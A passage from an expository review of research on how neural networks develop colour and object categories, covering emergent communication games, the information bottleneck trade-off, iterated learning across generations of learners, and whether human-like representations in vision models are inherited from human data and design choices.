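Chaabouni and colleagues think the ceiling comes from the discreteness of words, and they tested this by making messages less discrete. They fixed the minimum distance at the 50th percentile and trained some networks with REINFORCE, which keeps every message a single word, and others with Gumbel-Softmax at temperatures of 1, 5 and 10, which blends words more smoothly as the temperature rises.

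The temperature matters more than it might seem from those numbers, because a high temperature makes the signal close to continuous. Suppose a speaker gives one word a probability of 0.9 and divides the rest equally among the other 1,023. Leaving out the random term, that word makes up 90% of the blend at a temperature of 1, but only 0.6% at 5 and 0.24% at 10. At high temperatures the listener therefore has to read the colour from slight differences among 1,024 numbers, although the speaker can sharpen the signal somewhat by making its probabilities more extreme.

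Chaabouni and colleagues ran 60 pairs at each temperature and 180 with REINFORCE, which fails more often. The REINFORCE pairs developed significantly simpler systems than the others, even though their training gave the speaker a small bonus for spreading its choices over many words, a standard technique that should increase complexity. Among the Gumbel-Softmax pairs, complexity rose with temperature, and at a temperature of 10 the systems also fell clearly below the IB limit.

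Chaabouni and colleagues also considered whether the networks were too small to develop more complex vocabularies. The listener's size made no significant difference, and the speaker's size mattered only when the channel was discrete, where larger speakers developed simpler systems. The researchers suggest that when it is hard to get information across, a larger speaker uses its extra capacity to find a code that needs fewer bits. That is a reasonable guess, but the experiment doesn't test it.

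Another question left open is why single words make information hard to get across. One plausible reason is that they give the listener less practice. A listener that receives one word learns only about that word, so a rare word takes a long time to acquire a stable meaning, while a blend adjusts the listener's response to many words at once.

Kågebäck and colleagues seem to have found the opposite, since their networks divided colours in much the same way whether they trained with single words or with real-valued messages. The two results are compatible, though. Kågebäck and colleagues compared only systems with the same number of words, which hides any difference in complexity. Their real-valued messages also passed through a noisy channel, and the noise gradually forced each message to concentrate on one word. (One small hint does point the same way as the later study: some pairs that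 trained on real-valued messages ended up with 11 words, and none of those that trained on single words did.)

A discrete channel doesn't make every aspect of a code economical. People tend to use short words for the things they mention most often, but this pattern did not appear when Chaabouni, Dupoux and colleagues (2019), in *Anti-efficient encoding in emergent communication*, let networks send messages of varying length. Longer messages were apparently easier for the listener to tell apart, and the speaker had no incentive to keep them short. The human pattern began to emerge only after the researchers added a penalty for long messages. In the colour game every message is a single word, so length can't vary. Pressure to save effort, which bodies have and networks lack, may still be necessary for some of the features that make human vocabularies efficient.

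### Putting the trade-off into the objective

In the experiments so far, the balance between complexity and accuracy comes about indirectly. Mycal Tucker, Noga Zaslavsky and two colleagues made it part of what the networks learn to do, first in Tucker, Shah and colleagues (2022), *Towards Human-Agent Communication via the Information Bottleneck Principle*, and more fully in Tucker, Shah and colleagues (2025), *Towards Human-Like Emergent Communication via Utility, Informativeness, and Complexity*. Their networks maximize

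λ_U U − λ_I D − λ_C I(M;W)

U is utility, or success at the task. D is the average mismatch between the speaker's meaning and the listener's reconstruction of it, so D is low when words are informative. I(M;W) is complexity, and the three λs weight the terms.

The vocabulary with the most utility for a task is not always the most informative one. The 2025 paper gives the example of a passenger who must warn an inattentive driver using only two words. If the only task is to keep the car going straight, the best two words mean "straight" and "veering". If the driver should be able to work out the angle of the wheel, the best two words each cover half the circle of possible angles. The first vocabulary is ideal for its task but nearly useless for others. Tucker and colleagues expect human vocabularies to come from a balance of all three terms.

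The speaker's words are points in a learned space, whereas in the earlier games they were bare symbols. For each colour, the speaker computes the centre and width of a Gaussian distribution in this space, draws a random point from it, and sends the nearest word. Training adjusts both the words' positions and the distributions. The complexity penalty pulls all the distributions toward one standard distribution. As the penalty grows, the distributions for different colours overlap more, neighbouring colours end up with the same nearest word, and some words fall out of use.

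In Tucker and colleagues' 2022 experiments, words for similar colours ended up near each other. The squared correlation (r²) between the distance separating two colours' words and the distance separating the colours in CIELAB was 0.97, compared with 0.76 for networks that used bare symbols.

To produce a range of vocabularies, the 2025 study trained each pair for 40 passes through the game with utility and informativeness weighted equally, then raised the complexity penalty a little on each of 50 further passes. The vocabulary shrank as the penalty grew, and the systems stayed close to the IB limit across the range of complexity in the WCS. At one low level of complexity, the networks used five words, and their categories resembled those of Ifugao, a language of the Philippines. At a higher level, their categories resembled those of Chiquitano, a language of Bolivia.

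The system matched to each of the 110 WCS languages is only the nearest one available. The researchers took snapshots of the networks at many points as the penalty rose and, for each language, picked the snapshot with the lowest gNID, the version of NID for graded naming. The average gNID was 0.151, against 0.18 for the theoretically optimal systems, 0.42 for networks that used bare symbols and learned from utility alone, and 0.38 for a related network design that also learned without the extra terms. The utility-only networks were also further from the IB limit, at 0.06 and 0.08 bits on average, compared with 0.024 for the networks trained with the penalty.

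Picking the nearest of many snapshots makes the score look better. The utility-only networks could vary their vocabulary only when the researchers set its maximum size by hand, so they may have offered fewer candidates to choose from, which would explain part of their disadvantage. The gap between 0.151 and 0.18 is also small compared with the spread of 0.10 that the study reports for the latter. Networks with bare symbols that learned from all three terms did about as well as those with words in a learned space, so the gain in human likeness seems to come from the objective.

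Since the researchers supply the complexity penalty, these results can't show that communication alone produces simple vocabularies. The supplement to *Trading off Utility, Informativeness, and Complexity in Emergent Communication*, the conference version of this work by Tucker, Levy and colleagues, reports a more revealing experiment without the penalty. When the researchers set the weight on informativeness to zero, which is close to the conditions of Chaabouni and colleagues' game, the networks with bare symbols reached about 2.3 bits of complexity, compared with about 3.0 when the weight was 1.

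An ideal learner that gains from informativeness and pays nothing for complexity should go all the way to 8.4 bits. The networks stopped far short of that, and where they stopped depended on their design. Speakers whose words were points in a space conveyed about 3.5 bits about the colour whatever the weight on informativeness. Both kinds of speaker send discrete words, so discreteness alone can't explain why one vocabulary is richer than the other. Tucker and colleagues attribute the difference to the inductive biases of the two designs. (The bare-symbol networks often learned nothing at all unless they started out with a small complexity penalty, which the researchers then removed.)

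The 2025 paper also moves beyond colour, with an experiment in which networks communicated about 25,000 photographs, each named by about 36 English speakers. Putting more weight on informativeness helped the networks handle kinds of object that were not in their training data. The distances between their words best matched the distances between English words when the networks were about as informative as English speakers, and the match worsened when they were more informative. However, English categories had already shaped the game, because the two photographs in each training round always had different English names and the networks processed them through a pre-trained image model. The result is therefore weaker evidence than it may appear that people and networks settle on similar trade-offs.

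In a navigation task, where a speaker guides a listener to a spot on a map, raising the penalty made each word cover a larger region. The task uses no English words, so it is cleaner evidence that the trade-off works the same way in another domain. However, there is no human vocabulary to compare the result with.

### How far the results rule out biology

Chaabouni and colleagues conclude that because networks develop efficient and simple vocabularies, biological economy of effort cannot explain why people have them. In their abstract, they suggest more broadly that efficient colour categories don't depend on specific biological constraints of humans.

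The narrower conclusion, that simple colour vocabularies can arise without human laziness, has good support. Neural networks don't tire from speaking or have a working memory like ours, yet their vocabularies stopped at low complexity in two independent studies with different games and rewards. Laziness may still contribute to simple colour vocabularies in people.

Human vision is built into the colour experiments, which is a problem for the broader conclusion. In every colour game here, the speaker receives CIELAB coordinates, which already reflect the differences people see. CIELAB distances also determine the reward in Kågebäck and colleagues' game and the choice of distractors in Chaabouni and colleagues'. The researchers then use these distances to score each system's accuracy. Kågebäck and colleagues argue that their model separates communication from the details of human perception,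 but they also note that the CIELAB distances in the reward may be why their networks' categories resemble those a clustering algorithm finds in CIELAB.

In the earlier example of eight items in a ring, items 1 and 2 look alike to people, as do 3 and 4, 5 and 6, and 7 and 8. Suppose that to another species, 2 and 3 look alike, as do 4 and 5, 6 and 7, and 8 and 1. A good three-word vocabulary for that species is {2–5}, {6,7}, {8,1}, which gives it the full 1.5 bits of accuracy. The same vocabulary gives people only 0.89 bits, as before. The two species therefore need different categories to communicate efficiently, because their senses differ.

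Even if any agents with discrete signals reach efficient systems, human biology could still determine which colours go together. *Color naming reflects both perceptual structure and communicative need* (2018) argues that perception and communication both shape human colour words, and the network experiments are consistent with that. A stricter test would give the networks a different set of coordinates, such as the responses of a bee's eye or a warped copy of CIELAB, and score each vocabulary both in the networks' own space and in CIELAB. If the communication account is right, the systems should lie near the efficiency limit in the networks' own space and further from it in CIELAB. If the networks still produced human-like borders, something other than perception or communication would have to be responsible.

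The 2025 study also used human data to set how often each colour came up. Tucker and colleagues used an estimate of communicative need that Zaslavsky and colleagues had inferred from how people name colours. Chaabouni and colleagues avoided this by drawing all chips equally often, and their results held when they tried unequal frequencies.

The experimenters also make the signals discrete. They give the networks a list of separate symbols, and the networks only learn how to use them. Chaabouni and colleagues acknowledge that they have no direct evidence about how human language became discrete. They propose experiments in which people communicate with drawings, whistles or gestures, which can vary continuously, and note that in some earlier studies, people began to make such signals discrete as a system took shape. If people do this because of limits on hearing or memory, then biology shapes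 the vocabulary by shaping the channel.

The simulations also don't explain why some languages have more colour words than others. Kågebäck and colleagues vary the vocabulary by adding noise, Chaabouni and colleagues by changing how fine the distinctions have to be (discriminative need), and Tucker and colleagues by changing the penalty on complexity. All three methods produce a range of vocabularies like that of human languages. To find out which of these factors operates in real speech communities, researchers would need to measure how variable each community's surroundings are and how often its members need to tell similar shades apart. Chaabouni and colleagues chose to simulate discriminative need partly because there are no comparable data on how often different communities encounter each colour.

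## The case that categories come from the learner: built-in biases and transmission through generations

Tucker and colleagues' two network designs played the same game but settled on vocabularies of different complexity, probably because of the learners' own biases.

The strongest version of the argument that categories come from the learner starts from the fact that many category systems would serve a community about equally well, so usefulness alone can't explain which one it has. Every generation has to learn its system from a limited sample of other people's speech, and some systems are easier to learn than others. When learners make mistakes, they tend to replace a difficult distinction with an easier one. Over many generations, the difficult systems disappear and the easy ones remain, even if nobody judges them to be better.

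*Compositional Languages Emerge in a Neural Iterated Learning Model* (Ren, Guo and colleagues, 2020) gives an example with four objects (a blue box, a red box, a blue circle and a red circle) and four messages (*aa*, *ab*, *ba* and *bb*). There are 24 ways to give each object its own message, and a speaker and listener could score perfectly with any of them. In only eight does one letter always stand for the colour and the other for the shape. With eight colours, eight shapes and eight letters, the paper's formulas give about 3 billion structured systems among some 10⁸⁹ that would win the game. The game provides no reason to prefer a structured system, but someone learning one needs only 16 letter meanings instead of having to memorize 64 separate messages.

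### Where a chain of learners ends up

Iterated learning, in which each learner trains on a sample of the previous learner's output, makes the argument precise. Griffiths and Kalish (2007), in *Language Evolution by Iterated Learning With Bayesian Agents*, worked out where such a chain ends up if every learner is Bayesian. A Bayesian learner starts with a prior, which assigns each possible language h a probability P(h) before the learner has heard anything. After hearing some data d, the learner replaces it with the posterior:

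P(h | d) = P(d | h) P(h) / P(d)

P(d | h) is the probability that a speaker of language h would produce the data d, and P(d) is the average of P(d | h) over all languages, weighted by the prior. The learner then picks a language at random, in proportion to the posterior, and produces data for the next learner.

Griffiths and Kalish proved that the probability of each language in such a chain approaches its prior probability. If one generation's languages already follow the prior, the data they produce have exactly the distribution P(d) that the next generation expects. Different learners hear data that favour different languages, but the posteriors averaged over all the data equal the prior, so the next generation's languages also follow the prior. The chain approaches this distribution from any starting language because the first speaker's data influence the chain only once, while the prior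 influences every learner.

Griffiths and Kalish also analyse a case with only two languages, which can illustrate the theorem for colour with some invented numbers. Suppose languages A and B have the same two colour words but name half the chips differently. Every learner has a prior of 60% for A and 40% for B, and hears one random chip named by a speaker who uses the wrong word one time in ten. A learner who hears a B speaker adopts A 41% of the time, and a learner who hears an A speaker adopts B 27% of the time. If the chain starts with B, the probability that a learner speaks A is 41% after one generation, 54% after two and 58% after three, and it levels off at the prior of 60%. If learners heard more chips, they would switch less often in both directions, so the chain would take longer to reach 60%.

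Griffiths and Kalish show that if learners instead always choose the most probable language, the outcome depends on how much information passes between generations as well as on the prior. The table gives the long-run share of learners who speak A in the same example.

| Chips that A and B name differently | Learners pick in proportion to the posterior | Learners pick the most probable language |
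|---|---|---|
| 10% | 60% | 99% |
| 50% | 60% | 92% |
| 100% | 60% | 50% |

When the two languages seldom differ, most chips give the learner no evidence about which one is in use, and a learner who always picks the most probable language defaults to A. When they differ on every chip, a single word outweighs the prior, so the prior has no effect. Colour systems with slightly different borders are like the top row, so a mild preference for one border could make it nearly universal. A pattern found in almost every language may therefore reflect either a strong bias or a weak one that the chain has amplified.

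### What the theorem assumes

The theorem assumes that all learners share a prior, that they produce language in the same way, and that each learner knows how speakers produce their data. It also assumes that each learner hears only one speaker. When learners hear several, the outcome no longer depends on the prior alone. If a language includes expectations about how often things come up, the outcome also depends on the world. The chain must also be able to get from any language to any other, because it would get stuck in a language that no learner ever abandoned.

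Neural networks meet these conditions only roughly. Griffiths and Kalish intend their framework to cover them, treating the functions that a network's weights can represent as the hypotheses. Networks of the same design share a bias if their random starting weights are drawn in the same way. But an ordinary network doesn't store a prior or calculate a posterior. Training adjusts its weights step by step and then stops, so the result depends on the length of training as well as on the data, and different random starts may not produce languages in proportion to a posterior. A vocabulary with one word for everything is also unlikely to change, because a network that has seen only one word has learned nothing that would lead it to use another.

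Griffiths and Kalish also point out that a prior includes anything that makes a language easier to acquire, such as limits on memory, general-purpose learning methods and earlier experience with other things. It needn't consist of innate knowledge about language. Someone who has spent years looking at the world brings that experience to learning colour words, so a learner's bias can reflect the structure of the world.

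### Generations of neural networks

Ren and colleagues turned iterated learning into a training procedure for neural networks. The networks communicate about 64 objects, which vary in two attributes with eight possible values each. Each message is a sequence of two or three symbols.

1. The researchers start a new speaker and a new listener with random weights.
2. The speaker trains for a limited number of rounds on objects paired with the previous generation's messages. The listener then practises the game with this speaker, whose weights stay fixed.
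3. The two play the referential game together, and both learn by REINFORCE.
4. The speaker names the objects, and its messages become the training data for the next generation.

Ren and colleagues measured structure by topological similarity, which is the correlation across pairs of objects between how much the objects differ and how much their messages differ. It is 1 for a perfectly structured language. They first tested learning speed alone. New speakers and new listeners both learned a perfectly structured language faster than one with the same messages shuffled among the objects (similarity 0.21).

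In this test, a speaker trained on a poorly structured language at first used the messages in a more structured way than its data did, and only later learned the exceptions. The procedure depends on this, because if training stops early, the extra structure survives and the next generation starts from it.

In the four-object example, when a speaker learns to call the blue circle *ab*, the same update makes *a* a more likely first letter for similar objects, including the blue box. This makes the blue box's name easier to learn if it is *aa* and harder if it is *ba*.

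When speakers trained for only 100 rounds per generation, they learned almost nothing from their predecessors, and similarity averaged 0.20 over the last ten of 80 generations. The average rose to 0.94 with 2,000 rounds but fell to 0.84 with 8,000, presumably because speakers copied their data more faithfully, including the exceptions.

Ren and colleagues also kept eight objects out of training to test whether the pairs could communicate about unseen objects. The table shows how the results depended on which networks the researchers replaced in each generation.

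| Networks replaced each generation | Success on training objects | Success on unseen objects |
|---|---|---|
| Neither | 98.6% | 13.6% |
| Listener only | 94.3% | 9.4% |
| Speaker only | 97.6% | 59.8% |
| Both | 98.6% | 84.7% |

The pairs in the first and last rows played the game equally well with different kinds of language, so success at the game doesn't depend on which kind they use. The difference in language came from introducing learners who had to start afresh, and replacing the speaker had a much larger effect than replacing the listener.

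This is good evidence that a learner's preferences can accumulate over generations, but it is less direct evidence about categories. Every object in this game can have its own message, so the networks don't have to group anything. When words are scarce, the same tendency to treat similar inputs alike would presumably make similar things share a word. Carlsson, Dubhashi and Regier's chains of colour-naming networks test this more directly. Imel and Zaslavsky have since run chains with large language models.

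The networks also received each object as a list with separate places for the two attributes, so the structure of the language copied the structure of the input. In *The Emergence of Compositional Languages for Numeric Concepts Through Iterated Learning* (2019), structured languages became dominant when the input joined the codes for two quantities or showed the objects in a picture, but they didn't develop with a third way of encoding the same quantities. Which languages a network learns easily therefore depends partly on how researchers encode its input.

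### Learning without a partner

A learner's bias can also show up in a single network that never communicates. In *Ease of learning explains semantic universals*, Steinert-Threlkeld and Szymanik (2020) measured how easily neural networks learn different systems of meaning. For colour, they taught simple networks artificial naming systems. An online summary of the work reports that ease of learning correlated highly with how convex a system's categories were. They also found that networks more easily learned quantifiers (words such as *all* and *some*) that fit the patterns common to human languages.

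The colour result could explain why no human colour word covers scattered patches, but it says much less about where the borders fall.

Gyevnar, Dagan and colleagues (2022), in *Communicative Efficiency or Iconic Learning*, came closer to the question of borders. Their learner is a self-organizing map, a 13-by-13 grid whose cells each store a colour and a word. For each named colour chip, the algorithm finds the best-matching cell and shifts it and its neighbours toward the example. The neighbourhood starts large and shrinks with training, so the map learns broad regions before details. Gyevnar and colleagues chose this model because earlier research had found that it makes errors like those of children, who tend to apply a colour word too broadly.

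For each WCS language, 50 maps learned from chips and words sampled from the speakers' answers. The maps had no listener and received no reward for communicating successfully. Even so, each map's vocabulary stayed close to the IB limit throughout training, as it grew from nearly a single word to something like the adult system.

The WCS languages are already efficient, so the maps might only have been copying efficient data. Gyevnar and colleagues therefore also trained maps on a rotated version of each language, choosing the rotation that put it furthest from the limit. The maps learned the rotated languages less accurately, by about one standard deviation, and took somewhat longer. The maps' vocabularies also ended up closer to the limit than the languages they had learned from, and this shift was about twice as large for the rotated languages as for the real ones. Since one learner can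 make an inefficient system more efficient, a chain of learners could presumably improve it further.

Ease of learning might also explain why human colour vocabularies stay simple. When Gyevnar and colleagues trained maps on 42 theoretically optimal systems, the maps learned those with up to about 2.5 bits of complexity well and the more complex ones poorly. Few human languages exceed that level. However, the map's design makes large vocabularies harder to learn, because each example also changes neighbouring cells and the grid has only 169 cells. It is not known whether children find complex systems equally hard, and Gyevnar and colleagues note that data on how children learn colour words cover only a few languages.

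The learner account doesn't easily explain why human languages are close to optimal but not fully optimal. At the levels of complexity that human languages have, the maps learned the optimal systems much more accurately than the real languages. If ease of learning alone shaped languages, they should have become optimal. Gyevnar and colleagues don't know why they haven't.

### The learner's senses

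A learner's biases begin with its senses. The smallest difference in hue that people can detect, called the just-noticeable difference, varies across the spectrum. Baronchelli, Loreto and Puglisi (2015), in *Individual Biases, Cultural Evolution, and the Statistical Nature of Language Universals*, studied how this variation affects colour words in a population of simple simulated agents.

In the Category Game, two agents see a scene with several hues that differ by at least the just-noticeable difference. The speaker splits its categories if necessary to tell the hues apart, then names one hue. The listener guesses which hue was named, and both adjust their words according to the result. Successful words later spread across neighbouring categories, and the population settles on between 5 and 25 colour words, although its agents can distinguish hundreds of hues.

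The researchers gave some populations the human curve and others a flat one with the same average. They compared how widely colour words were spread across populations, using the measure from Kay and Regier's study of the WCS. Words were about 1.14 times as dispersed in the flat-curve populations as in the human-curve ones. In the WCS, the randomly rotated surveys were also 1.14 times as dispersed as the real one, on average.

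The agreement is impressive for such a simple model, but the two ratios aren't directly comparable, because the simulation includes only hue and its baseline is a flat curve, not a set of rotated languages. The measure also doesn't test where the categories are. When Baronchelli and colleagues turned the human curve upside down, the ratio fitted the WCS worse, though not dramatically. More irregular curves also fitted worse, because they made the populations agree with each other more than real languages do.

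The uneven curve also did not determine any one population's words. Among the roughly 1,300 populations that ended up with 14 categories, some had patterns far from the typical one because early conventions limited what could develop later. Baronchelli and colleagues call the curve a weak bias, whose effect appears only in statistics over many populations. The learner account could thus explain why languages vary even though their speakers have similar eyes.

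The curve might reflect the environment as well as the learner. *How Convolutional Neural Network Architecture Biases Learned Opponency and Colour Tuning* (Harris, Mihai and Hare, 2020) discusses a hypothesis that attributes the curve's shape to the colours of natural scenes. If that is right, the environment shaped the bias that then shaped the words.

### The learner's architecture

Harris and colleagues studied how the design of a vision network affects how it encodes colour. They trained 2,490 networks, most to recognise objects in small photographs. In every network, all visual information passed through an early layer, the bottleneck, which had between 1 and 32 channels. The researchers called a unit colour-opponent if some hues raised its response above its level for a black image and others lowered it below that level, as in cells early in the primate visual system.

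Almost every unit in the narrowest bottlenecks became colour-opponent. Deep networks with narrow bottlenecks developed a simple code based on the red, green and blue channels of the input. Shallow networks with wide bottlenecks developed a more complicated one in which some units responded most to particular hues, such as orange-red. Networks with random weights had no opponent units, so the units arose through training, but their number and what they encoded depended on the network's design.

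In a control experiment that helps to separate the learner's influence from the world's, Harris and colleagues shifted every hue in the training photographs by 90 degrees around the colour circle and trained new networks. The preference for orange-red moved by exactly 90 degrees, to green, so it came from the photographs. Most opponent units, however, still preferred hues at the extremes of the input channels, though which extremes they preferred changed. The input format therefore largely determined which hues were available to the units, and the photographs determined which of those they favoured.

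This comes close to testing whether colour categories follow the world, but it concerns the tuning of single units, and a network can have units tuned to orange-red without treating orange-red as a category. The effect of the bottleneck also varied with the task. It was much weaker in networks trained to read house numbers, where colour hardly matters. In networks trained on a large collection of more detailed photographs, which they classified poorly, the effect faded quickly as the bottleneck widened.

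### Telling learning and communication apart

The learner account and the communication account often make the same predictions, and Gyevnar and colleagues explain why. They treat both learning and communication as compression: a learner has to fit experience into a few concepts without losing too much, and a speaker has to fit meanings into a few words. If the learner generalizes from one colour to others in the same way that a speaker's meanings blur into each other, the two problems have the same best solutions. This holds for colour in their model because the learner and the speaker both use distances in CIELAB. It may not hold for number, because models of how people communicate about quantities often rely on an approximate sense of number, while models of how children learn number words often rely on the ability to keep track of a few individual objects.

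An experiment can separate the two accounts by changing either the communication task or the learner and keeping the other fixed. If the same networks develop different categories when their listeners need finer distinctions, communication shapes the categories. Chaabouni and colleagues found a gradual effect of this kind. If networks of different designs develop different categories from the same inputs and the same game, the learner shapes them. Tucker and colleagues' result supports the learner account only for complexity, since it doesn't show that the two designs also put their category borders in different places.

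The learner account has more trouble explaining why vocabularies don't shrink to a single word for everything, which would be the easiest system to learn. A chain of Bayesian learners avoids this only if their prior already favours richer languages. Ren and colleagues relied on the game to weed out ambiguous messages. Gyevnar and colleagues' maps were trained without a game, but they learned from adults whose languages were already informative. The maps show that learning can preserve useful distinctions and tidy up their borders, but not that learners would have invented those distinctions.

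## The case that the match is inherited from human data and human design choices

Gyevnar and colleagues trained their maps on colour chips that speakers had named, so the training data already contained human categories. The same is true, though less obviously, of most networks whose categories resemble ours. People take the photographs, write the captions, choose the classes and decide when training ends. We should identify where people have already introduced their categories before we attribute a match to the world, communication or the learner.

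A match supports an explanation only if the match would have been less likely had the explanation been false. A network that learns from human labels will group dogs together whether or not dogs form a natural group, and it would group whales with fish if the labels did. Its agreement with people about dogs therefore provides almost no evidence about whether the world forces that category on every learner.

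### Where people's categories get in

| Route | Example |
|---|---|
| Input spaces fitted to human senses | The colour games give the speaker CIELAB coordinates. |
| Features taken from human theory | A network receives each relative as a list of sex, generation and side of the family, which are distinctions anthropologists use to describe kinship words. |
| Labels | An image classifier learns to sort photographs into classes that people chose. |
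| Photographs | People photograph a cup from the side, in the middle of the frame, because they want a picture of a cup. |
| Text | A caption calls the animal in the picture a dog. |
| The number of categories | A researcher asks a clustering algorithm for as many groups as English has words. |
| Stopping rules | A researcher ends training when the network's accuracy equals that of people. |

Researchers can also bring in human categories after training, when they decide what a network has learned. *Five points to check when comparing visual perception in humans and machines* (Funke, Borowski and colleagues, 2021) includes a case study of human bias affecting how researchers interpret such a comparison.

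Labels pass on the categories themselves, whereas CIELAB passes on only the distances between colours. Even so, a network that starts from CIELAB is given human colour discrimination, which networks that learn from photographs don't seem to acquire. *Do Vision Encoders Exhibit Human-like Color Thresholds?* (2026) compared the colour differences that image models can detect with those that people can. The score is the area of colour space that the human and model regions share, divided by the total area they cover, so identical regions score 1. The best models scored about 0.22, which for two regions of equal size would mean sharing about 36% of their area. Huh and colleagues' pixel counts did roughly recover the layout of CIELAB, but a rough layout is weak evidence about fine differences.

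Labels can contribute to the match even when they are very coarse. Mehta and Bonner (2026), in *Extremely coarse learning objectives induce human-aligned representations in AI vision models*, trained hundreds of networks on ImageNet, a standard collection of about a million photographs in 1,000 classes, and varied only the labels. To make coarse classes, they took an already trained network, found the direction in which its representations of the photographs vary most, and split the photographs at the median. Further splits gave 4, 8 and up to 64 classes. New networks then learned these classes from scratch.

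A label carries at most 3 bits when there are eight classes, compared with about 10 bits when there are 1,000. Yet networks trained on eight classes matched or exceeded the 1,000-class networks in how closely they resembled responses in high-level visual cortex, in both people and macaques. The networks with coarse labels also agreed better with human similarity judgements than any other model in the comparison. But when Mehta and Bonner derived the classes from raw pixels, which mostly separates images by properties such as brightness and contrast, the networks resembled visual cortex less than an untrained network did.

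This seems to support the inheritance view, because the useful 3 bits came from networks that had themselves learned from human labels or captions. Mehta and Bonner found similar trends with labels they wrote by hand and with labels from WordNet, a hierarchical database of English words. But they also found them with labels derived from DINOv3, a self-supervised model, so human labels can't be the only route, although DINOv3 did learn from photographs that people had taken. The experiment also shows how much the number of categories matters as a design choice. A researcher who tries several numbers and reports the one that gives the most human-like network has tuned the result to match people.

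### Which factors move likeness to human judgements

If a network's human-like categories come from its data and training task, then changing those should change how human-like it is, and changing its architecture should matter less. *Human alignment of neural network representations* (Muttenthaler, Dippel and colleagues, 2022) tests this by comparing many pretrained networks. Its main human data come from THINGS, a collection of images of 1,854 kinds of object. In an earlier study, 5,301 people looked at three of these images at a time and picked the odd one out, giving 1.46 million answers. Muttenthaler and colleagues found the two images in each triplet that a network represented most similarly and counted the third as its choice. Guessing would match the human answers 33% of the time. The highest achievable agreement is about 67%, because people disagree with each other about triplets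 such as a knife, a table and a candelabra.

A network's accuracy on ImageNet barely predicted its agreement with people (r = 0.10). ImageNet accuracy did predict success on odd-one-out tests whose right answers came from existing category labels, so the weak correlation wasn't a general fault of the odd-one-out test. Among networks with the same architecture, agreement with people differed substantially depending on the training objective. Architecture made little difference when the objective was the same, and the number of parameters made none. The pattern was the same for two other sets of human judgements, in which people arranged images on a screen by similarity.

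Networks trained on image captions, or on a very large collection of classified images, were the most human-like, but this was clear only after Muttenthaler and colleagues fitted a linear transformation of each network's representations to some of the human answers. On held-out images, these networks then matched 60 to 61.5% of human answers. A model built directly from the human answers reached 64%. The caption data sets ranged from 400 million to 6.6 billion images with little difference in the result, so Muttenthaler and colleagues doubt that more data would close the gap.

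Human categories could enter a network through its training data and objective, the two factors that mattered. These factors also determine how much of the world a network is exposed to, and a larger and more varied collection of photographs covers more of it. The result therefore fits both accounts and mainly weakens the idea that architecture makes a network human-like. The method also favours human categories in two ways. The linear transformation uses human answers, so it adds some human data to the network it is meant to measure. And every category in THINGS has a concrete English noun, so the test can't detect categories that English speakers don't name.

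The networks that learn human labels best are not the most human-like, which is awkward for a simple version of the inheritance view, in which human labels make networks human-like. *Quantifying task-relevant representational similarity using decision variable correlation* found that, among 43 ImageNet networks, the more accurate ones agreed less with monkey visual cortex. Average agreement was a modest 0.29. A defender of the view could reply that ImageNet's classes are far finer than the distinctions people usually care about, and Mehta and Bonner's results make that reply plausible. But defenders would then need to specify which human categories networks inherit, since "human labels" covers both ImageNet's fine classes and the broader distinctions people usually make.

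### The same comparison with brain data

In 2024, Colin Conwell and colleagues compared the same kinds of factor against brain recordings. According to *Only Brains Align with Brains* (Höfling, Tangemann and colleagues, 2026), Conwell's team found that very different architectures can match the brain about equally well, and that the variety of images in a network's "visual diet" was the most consistent influence.

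Later studies mostly agree that the images matter, but disagree somewhat about which images help and about the effect of network size. Raugel, Szafraniec and colleagues (2025), in *Disentangling the Factors of Convergence between Brains and Computer Vision Models*, ran the more controlled experiment because they trained their own networks. They kept the self-supervised design, network size and number of images (10 million) the same, and changed only the kind of image: everyday photographs, satellite images or microscope images of cells. They then measured how well a linear function of each network's activity predicted people's brain responses to natural images. All three networks became more brain-like with training, but the one trained on everyday photographs scored highest on every measure.

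Raugel and colleagues suggest that everyday photographs resemble what human brains are exposed to. That may be right, but the sets of training images differ in several ways. Satellite images don't show cups and dogs, and they aren't framed by a photographer who centers such objects. The test pictures were also ordinary photographs, so the networks trained on cells and satellite images were tested on a kind of image absent from their training data. The experiment shows that the data matter, but not which property of the data is responsible for the match.

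Unlike in Muttenthaler and colleagues' study, model size mattered a little. Going from 21 million to 1.1 billion parameters raised the average score from 0.096 to 0.107 when the training images were the same. Training mattered more. The main model scored 0.03 before training, when it had seen no human data, and 0.09 afterward. *Comparison of deep neural networks to spatio-temporal cortical dynamics* (Cichy, Khosla and colleagues, 2016) had already found that architecture alone produces some similarity to the brain, but that the network's layers lined up with the brain's processing stages only after training on object categories.

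Training on more images doesn't always help a network predict brain responses. *How well do models of visual cortex generalize* compared two architectures trained on ImageNet and on larger collections, including 400 million captioned images and 3.5 billion Instagram images. With both architectures, training on ImageNet gave the best predictions of how neurons respond. The collections also came with different training tasks, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the images. A smaller experiment isolates the task somewhat better. *A computational deep learning investigation of animacy perception in the human brain* compared the standard ImageNet network with networks trained further toward either an animal bias or an object bias. In a region towards the front of the visual object areas, which itself has a strong animal bias, the correlations with brain responses were 0.18 for the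 animal-biased network, 0.11 for the object-biased one and 0.08 for the standard one. Building in a human distinction made the network more human-like, though all three correlations are low.

Höfling and colleagues give a reason to distrust all of these rankings. They compared 47 models with the responses of ten people watching three-second videos. In most brain regions, several models were statistically equivalent to the best one, even though they differed in architecture, data and objective. With the linear method, the best models predicted a person's brain responses at least as well as other people's responses did, so the test could not separate them. When a study finds that architecture has no effect on brain likeness, its measure may be too insensitive to detect one. Höfling and colleagues propose a stricter test, in which a model that matches one brain region must also match the other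 regions as closely as that region does. Even top-ranked models often failed it.

### Human data as evidence about the world

An obvious objection to the inheritance view is that photographs record patterns that exist in the world. Fur, four legs and a wet nose occur together in pictures of dogs because they occur together in dogs, not because photographers chose to combine them. Text also carries information about the world, since people who write about dogs mostly write true things about them. *Object representations in the human brain reflect the co-occurrence statistics* found that separate models of which objects and which words occur together predict responses in neighbouring and partly overlapping areas of visual cortex. *High-level visual representations in the human brain* (Doerig, Kietzmann and colleagues, 2025) found that these representations align with those of large language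 models, which learn mainly from text. It would be odd for text to predict so much about vision if it recorded only human conventions.

A second reply is that different networks learn some of the same dimensions. Chen and Bonner (2025), in *Universal dimensions of visual representation*, found this across networks with different designs, tasks and training data, and the shared dimensions were also the ones most similar to the brain. Fewer than ten per network accounted for nearly all of the similarity they measured. Mahner, Roth and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing Universal Object Representations Across Vision Models*, extended this to 162 models, mostly from Conwell and colleagues' collection. They reduced each model to 50 dimensions and scored each dimension by how reliably it reappeared in the other models. Models with more widely shared dimensions predicted human odd-one-out choices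 better (r = 0.76). Architecture, model size and the amount of training data didn't explain which models had them. Mahner and colleagues suggest that the shared dimensions reflect "aspects of the visual world itself".

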